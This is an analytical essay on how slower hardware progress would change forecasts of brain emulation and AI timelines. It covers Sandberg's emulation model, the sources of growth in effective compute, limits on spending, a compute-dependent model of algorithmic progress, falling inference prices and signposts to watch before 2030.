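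The random shocks may shrink as progress slows, which would offset part of this. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster trends also had larger shocks, with the shock size K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the annual rate of improvement. By that formula, going from a doubling every two years to one every eight would cut K from 0.28 to 0.09. The error in years at a given horizon would then rise by about a fifth instead of fourfold. However, the formula compares different technologies, and a single technology may not become more predictable when it slows. Smaller shocks also wouldn't reduce uncertainty over the threshold.

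### Medians and the chance of never

If hardware might hit a ceiling below the threshold, some scenarios have no arrival date. The average date is then undefined, however unlikely those scenarios are. Leaving them out gives an average that assumes hardware reaches the threshold. A median can still exist, because it is the date by which hardware has reached the threshold in half of all scenarios. The forecaster can separately state the chance that hardware never reaches it.

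Farmer and Lafond had a similar reason to forecast median costs. In their model, uncertainty in the trend makes the expected cost go to infinity at long horizons because a few extreme cases pull it up, while the median remains reasonable.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) shows how much the chance that a milestone is never reached can matter. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios by drawing random values for the level of detail an emulation needs, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and the time that brain scanning and neuroscience will take. For hardware, he fitted S-shaped curves, which level off, to random samples of historical data. Emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Hardware came last in 56 percent of scenarios, and slower hardware necessarily delays emulation only in those.

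| Hardware data and curve | Median date, if emulation arrives | Scenarios where hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee's data, S-curve | 2064 | 20% |
| Nordhaus's data, S-curve | 2059 | 51% |
| Exponential curve | 2115 | none |

The version with Nordhaus's data gives the earliest date when only the scenarios that reach the threshold are counted. More than half never reach it, so there is no median date across all of its scenarios. For Koh and Magee's data, including the scenarios that never reach the threshold moves the median from 2064 to the early 2070s. The exponential curve has no ceiling, so it eventually reaches any threshold, but it gives the latest date because it follows the slower long-run trend instead of the speed-up after 2000.

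The difference between 20 and 51 percent is striking because, according to AI Impacts, both data sets draw heavily on figures that Moravec collected. An S-curve fitted to data from before growth levels off gives little information about where the ceiling is. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, give the example of Theodore Modis, a critic of exponential forecasts, who fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of people in the United States. Use has since passed 90 percent.

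Sandberg's ceilings are probably too high. In his median scenario for 2100, one dollar buys hardware that performs 7.7 × 10²⁶ instructions per second. Even at 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, the optimistic limit that Davidson and colleagues calculated for computers that erase information, that hardware would draw about 26 megawatts. Sandberg acknowledges that his model leaves out energy costs and that some scenarios need more electricity than the world now produces. Including those costs could only delay emulation or raise the share of scenarios in which it never arrives.

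Random shocks alone would hardly ever prevent fifty years' worth of Moore's law progress from eventually arriving. With K = 0.2 and 50 years of data, the estimated trend has a standard error of about 3 percent a year. Even at a slowdown factor of four, hardware improves by almost 9 percent a year, three standard errors above zero. The probability that the progress never arrives therefore has to come from a judgment about physics and economics, which a forecaster should state.

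### When a loose bound is enough

Hanson's "within 200 years" avoids much of this difficulty, since it is true whether the hardware arrives in 2100 or 2200. But its chance of being true depends on whether a fourfold slowdown is a worst case or a best guess. At a steady fourfold slowdown, the expected gain by 2213 is exactly 25 doublings, so random errors would leave hardware short of the target about half the time. With the illustrative standard error of nine doublings, the chance of reaching the target by then is about 82 percent if the best guess is a threefold slowdown, and more than 99 percent if it is twofold.

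Hanson offered four as a limit, which suggests that his best guess was lower and fits his phrase "pretty likely." These percentages don't account for a possible ceiling on hardware progress. If there is a 20 percent chance that progress stops before 25 doublings, the 82 percent falls to about 65 percent.

A bound like this is useful for deciding whether a technology deserves attention. A philosopher asking whether people might one day run as software, or a library planning to preserve records for centuries, loses little by not knowing the decade. Someone choosing when to build a brain-scanning facility needs a more precise date than a 200-year range provides. The bound is also hard to disprove within a lifetime unless the forecaster adds an earlier milestone, such as the 76-fold gain expected by 2063 even if progress stays four times slower than Moore's law.

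For brain emulation, signs of progress may be more useful than either. Sandberg expects plenty of warning if hardware is the last obstacle, because researchers would emulate smaller animals first. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human. If computing needs grow in proportion, a mouse emulation should become affordable ten doublings before a human one. That would give people about 20 years to prepare at the old rate, or about 80 at a slowdown factor of four.

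## What slower hardware would change in AI forecasts

Sandberg and Bostrom gave their brain emulation a fixed budget, so only cheaper hardware could bring its date forward. AI developers, however, have spent more on computing every year and have found algorithms that get the same results from fewer operations. Slower hardware therefore delays AI much less than it delays an emulation, at least while spending keeps growing.

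### What drives effective compute

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm needs a third as many operations for the same performance, effective compute triples without any new chips. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year over the past decade, computing per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25-fold growth in effective compute a year, which the report rounds down to tenfold, or one order of magnitude.

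Hardware supplies 0.18 orders of magnitude of the yearly growth in effective compute, spending supplies 0.40, and algorithms supply 0.48. A fourfold slowdown in hardware removes three quarters of the 0.18, so effective compute grows by about 0.87 orders of magnitude a year instead of 1.0. Growth that would have taken ten years then takes eleven and a half. If spending also stops growing, the rate falls to about 0.47, and the same growth takes 21 years.

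The algorithmic factor is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at two- to sixfold a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites an older estimate for image recognition, a doubling every 16 months, or 1.7-fold a year. Depending on which figure is right, hardware accounts for between 13 and 22 percent of the growth in effective compute.

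Slower growth in computing means slower AI progress because returns to computing diminish. Each tenfold increase in computing cuts a language model's prediction error by a roughly constant percentage. *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin's 2023 essay on AI after Moore's law, puts this at about 11 percent. The error therefore falls by about 11 percent a year if computing grows tenfold annually, but by only about 5 percent if it grows about threefold (0.47 orders of magnitude). It is much harder to say how much a given cut in error adds to a model's useful abilities.

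### Why spending must slow down

TrendForce forecasts that nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion on capital investment in 2026, up 106 percent from 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Not all of this is for AI. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed the output of the world economy in a little over five years. TrendForce expects growth to slow to 60 percent in 2027, though it has raised that forecast from 50 percent.

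Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, warned that AI investment would matter to whole economies within five years and become unaffordable within ten if models kept growing at the same pace. The first prediction has already come true. In the United States, computing infrastructure now accounts for about 1.5 percent of GDP, up from an average of 0.7 percent between 2015 and 2022, according to Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*. In the central case of a Brookings paper, AI infrastructure averages 3.63 percent of US GDP through 2032, a larger share than in two earlier American infrastructure booms (EconoTimes, *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*).

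If spending could rise no higher than 15 percent of GDP, ten times its current share, it would reach that limit in only two and a half years at the recent pace of 2.5-fold growth a year. After that, it could grow no faster than the economy. AI might enlarge the economy. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* gives scenarios in which AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. But even 58 points would raise the limit on spending by a factor of only about 1.6, equal to half a year of spending growth at the recent pace.

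Construction times also slow spending. Investors prefer to build in stages and check the returns before committing more money, and each stage takes longer than the last. A company can buy chips in about six months, but a large data center with its own power plant takes two to three years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. The delay could be shorter, since xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

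AI computing power shows little sign of a plateau so far. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, and OpenAI's forecasts imply that its data center capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year until 2027, compared with threefold from 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). Epoch AI also reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter across the industry is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

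Hardware progress matters much more to distant forecasts than to near ones because growth in spending has to slow. Suppose spending rises tenfold between 2026 and 2030 and then grows by 3 percent a year with the economy. A fourfold hardware slowdown that begins in 2026 would leave developers in 2030 with 3.4 times less computing than they would otherwise have, a smaller factor than they now gain in a year. By 2060 they would have about 30,000 times less. Spending grows only 2.4-fold over those last thirty years, so nearly all the growth in computing has to come from better hardware.

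### Do algorithms need more computing?

The figures of 0.87 and 0.47 are based on the assumption that algorithms keep improving threefold a year regardless of what happens to computing. That may be too optimistic, because researchers need compute to train models and find out whether a new algorithm works. Whitfill and colleagues built their model of compute slowdowns on this dependence on compute.

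They measure progress by time horizon, a statistic from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of the tasks, in hours of work for a human expert, that AI agents complete half of the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. The model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing used for training, A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the computing used for experiments. The second equation has the same form as the one Bloom and colleagues used for chips, but with experiments in place of researchers. The exponent β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much an increase in experiments speeds up research. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. When both uses of computing grow at the same rate g, the time horizon grows at the rate

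γ(1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1 percent more training compute. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, ten times as much computing makes the time horizon nearly eight times as long. If the growth of computing halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

The table applies this idea to the factors from Genewein and colleagues, without rounding their total down. It shows the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude a year.

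| Change | Algorithms keep improving threefold a year | Algorithms slow in proportion to computing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Hardware improves four times more slowly | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Spending stops growing | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.52 | 0.08 |

In the worst case, effective compute grows by only about 20 percent a year and takes more than twelve years to rise tenfold. The right-hand column also shows that a fourfold hardware slowdown cuts overall progress by less than a quarter while spending grows, but by three quarters when spending is flat.

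Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts that, among AI models built with the same algorithms, the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and that the slope is the same in every family. They tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family comes in several sizes trained in much the same way. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95 percent after a correction for models with too much or too little training data for their size. This support is limited because they had to infer many of the time horizons from scores on other tests, and because the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

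Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, which imply slower growth after about 2028. In that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half of the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. They also found weak evidence that task length increases more slowly with computing for larger models, and when they included this effect, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. All of these delays come from slower growth in spending. The researchers assume that computing per dollar keeps improving at its rate from 2018 to 2025, so a hardware slowdown would make the delays longer.

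The weakest assumption is that experiments, rather than people or AI systems doing research, limit algorithmic progress. This rules out runaway software improvement on a fixed stock of chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. If their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, OpenAI's recent pace, halving the growth of computing cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. But millions of AI researchers might find much better ways to use the same experiments, and the model cannot show whether they would.

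*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another reason to link algorithmic progress to growth in computing power. Most algorithmic gains so far have helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until developers have enough computing power to exploit it, so AI abilities stagnate if computing power stops growing. But researchers may have found algorithms that favor large models because they were working with larger and larger models. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for improvements that work at a fixed size, and the right-hand column would then be too pessimistic.

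### Cheaper AI and better AI

Hardware matters more for creating new AI abilities than for making existing ones cheap. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how quickly the price of reaching a given score on standard tests fell, using what companies charged to run language models between April 2024 and November 2025.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell 5.3-fold a year among the models that gave the best scores for their price. Among models with openly available weights, it fell 4.6-fold. Any company can run these models, so competition should already keep profit margins on them low. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attribute the difference, a factor of about 1.15, to growing competition. Hardware costs fell by about 30 percent a year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves a factor of 3.2 for algorithms, with a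 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this is close to the rate at which model training has become more efficient.

If hardware had improved a quarter as fast, the price would still have fallen about fourfold a year. The difference adds up over a decade but hardly matters to users. If hardware improves 1.5-fold and algorithms threefold each year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $300 in ten years. If hardware improved a quarter as fast, the same job would cost about $6,000.

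However, some of the algorithmic savings depend on computing. For example, Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as an algorithmic gain. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a large one, so someone must first train the large model.

The best models have meanwhile become more expensive to run. The cost of a record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year because record-setting models were larger and reasoned for longer. At a fixed cost per test, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast as when costs could rise. Rising costs explained much less of the progress on a mathematics test and a software engineering test, though the software data are sparse. So a hardware slowdown could seriously delay abilities that no model yet has, but it would barely affect how soon today's abilities become cheap.

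### Will AI get there before computing slows?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that computing for AI can keep growing exponentially until around 2030, but that experts disagree about what happens next. Many forecasters expect some slowdown. The main dispute is over whether AI will pass the most important thresholds before that happens.

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026 by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people) could arrive by then. According to 80,000 Hours, time horizons have doubled every four months since 2024, much faster than the seven-month doubling time Whitfill and colleagues used in their forecast. By September 2026, leading models could complete tasks of over 16 hours half of the time and tasks of about three hours 80 percent of the time. At that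 pace, AI would reach month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) in late 2027 at 50 percent reliability and around August 2028 at 80 percent. The compute slowdown would then come too late to delay either milestone.

This speed-up is also hard to explain with the compute model, in which time horizons accelerate only if computing does. Epoch AI's figures for training compute still fit a single trend of fivefold growth a year since 2020. Part of the acceleration probably came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reasoning its way to correct answers. That boost may not last. In 2024 reinforcement learning took a tiny fraction of training compute, so developers could expand it very quickly. It now takes more than half, so it can grow only about as fast as the total.

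AI could also take over the research. 80,000 Hours thinks the resulting feedback loop in software could produce three to five years of progress in less than one. Most of that progress would come from better use of existing chips, so slower hardware would do little to prevent it. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes an obstacle similar to Amdahl's law, in which some research steps have to wait for others, so even millions of automated researchers may speed up research by much less than their number suggests.

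*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post, estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, while their cost grew 2.35-fold. At that pace, the leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post considers $770 billion out of reach unless AI has become far more useful by then. Once budgets stop growing, computing power grows only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would then take 22 years, until 2050.

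Developers would also run short of text. A model of the size expected for 2028 or 2029 could need 1,400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) to train most efficiently, while the largest disclosed datasets at the time held about 40 trillion. Training on the same text repeatedly helps only up to a point.

Some of this now looks too pessimistic. The post doubted that reinforcement learning gave models new abilities rather than drawing out ones they already had. Since then, AI has solved many open problems in mathematics. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours article forecast that AI would score 97 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, in 2030, but models had already mastered it by September 2026. One commenter on the post also argued for a milder slowdown, with computing growing 1.56-fold a year as factories make more chips and profit margins shrink. That would bring the second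 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. According to 80,000 Hours, a shortage of the machines that print chips could limit growth in chip production to 20 percent a year from 2029. Because chips would also improve, computing would still grow at a similar rate, about 50 percent a year. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if the number of researchers also grew more slowly.

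Earlier warnings of a slowdown came too soon. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wrote in the early 2020s that a slowdown might already have begun. Constantin calculated in 2023 that slow memory could limit the growth of training compute to threefold by 2030, though she thought better algorithms might loosen that limit. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the models of 2024 already used about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4 had in 2022. But the current argument for a slowdown depends partly on the size of the economy, which developers cannot engineer around as they did slow memory.

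### What to look for by 2030

If AI is going to pass the main thresholds before hardware progress slows, it should be able to do month-long tasks reliably in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later. AI companies' revenue, now about $100 billion a year, should approach $10 trillion around 2030. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think that, on current trends, AI tools would make programmers at AI companies 20 times as productive in 2028, enough to speed up AI research noticeably. But the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did.

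If the slowdown comes first, the cost of the largest training system should level off at or below about $140 billion, and computing power should grow by roughly 40 to 60 percent a year. AI would be excellent at work with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, but still unreliable on long, poorly defined projects. Revenue growth would fall as companies finished automating the easier tasks.

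Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects AI progress to slow some time after computing growth does, because developers take time to learn to use the computing they have already bought. If computing growth slows sharply by 2029, the effect on AI progress might not be obvious until 2031 or 2032. Orders for data centers and chip factories should give an earlier signal. The largest known AI data center has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, and Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be growth of about 2.2-fold a year, well below 3.55-fold, though another company could still announce a larger data center or train a model across several sites.

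80,000 Hours very roughly gives a 40 percent chance to transformative AI within the next few years, 30 percent to a slower path that reaches it before 2036, and 30 percent to everything else, including decades of more ordinary progress. Hanson's slowdown factor matters most in the last set of scenarios. If spending stays flat, another 2,000-fold increase in computing would take 22 years without a slowdown, but 88 years at a slowdown factor of four.
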